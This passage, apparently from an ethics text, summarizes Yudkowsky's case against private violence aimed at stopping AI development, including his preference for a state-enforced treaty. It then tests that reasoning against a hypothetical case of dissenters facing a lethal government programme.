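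Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has warned for more than twenty years that AI could kill everyone, published an essay after the attack arguing that only law can prevent extinction. He thinks a ban on superhuman AI has to apply everywhere, because a system built in one country could kill people in all the others. In his view, an attack on one executive or company does not bring such a ban closer. Investors would replace the executive, researchers would move to other companies, and other buyers would take the chips. Stopping 5 per cent of AI research would not save 5 per cent of humanity, since everyone would still die slightly later. He compares violence to a parent killing puppies in the hope of curing a child's cancer, which does not work however desperate the parent is.

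Yudkowsky proposes a treaty that the great powers would enforce, as a last resort, by bombing an illegal data centre with conventional weapons. He argues that this state force differs from private violence because people can learn what the law forbids, predict how the state will respond, and avoid it, but they can't predict or avoid attacks by an unknown number of private individuals.

Some readers were troubled that his case against murder seemed to depend on whether murder would work. He has denied that he would approve of murder if it worked, and referred to an older essay in which he argued that people too easily convince themselves that their own wrongdoing serves a noble purpose. This is a stronger objection to private violence than the argument that it would fail, because it applies even when a plan looks certain to succeed. It also gives the dissenters a reason to distrust any plan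 for force that they cannot defend to people outside their own group.

His argument from failure applies only partly to the running case. He was writing about a technology that many companies and countries are developing at once, whereas the programme in version A belongs to one government. Stopping it would save the people whom that government intends to kill, even if another country went ahead with its own. His argument about law applies even less, because the law requires the dissenters' deaths, so they can predict exactly what the state will do to them but cannot avoid it by obeying.
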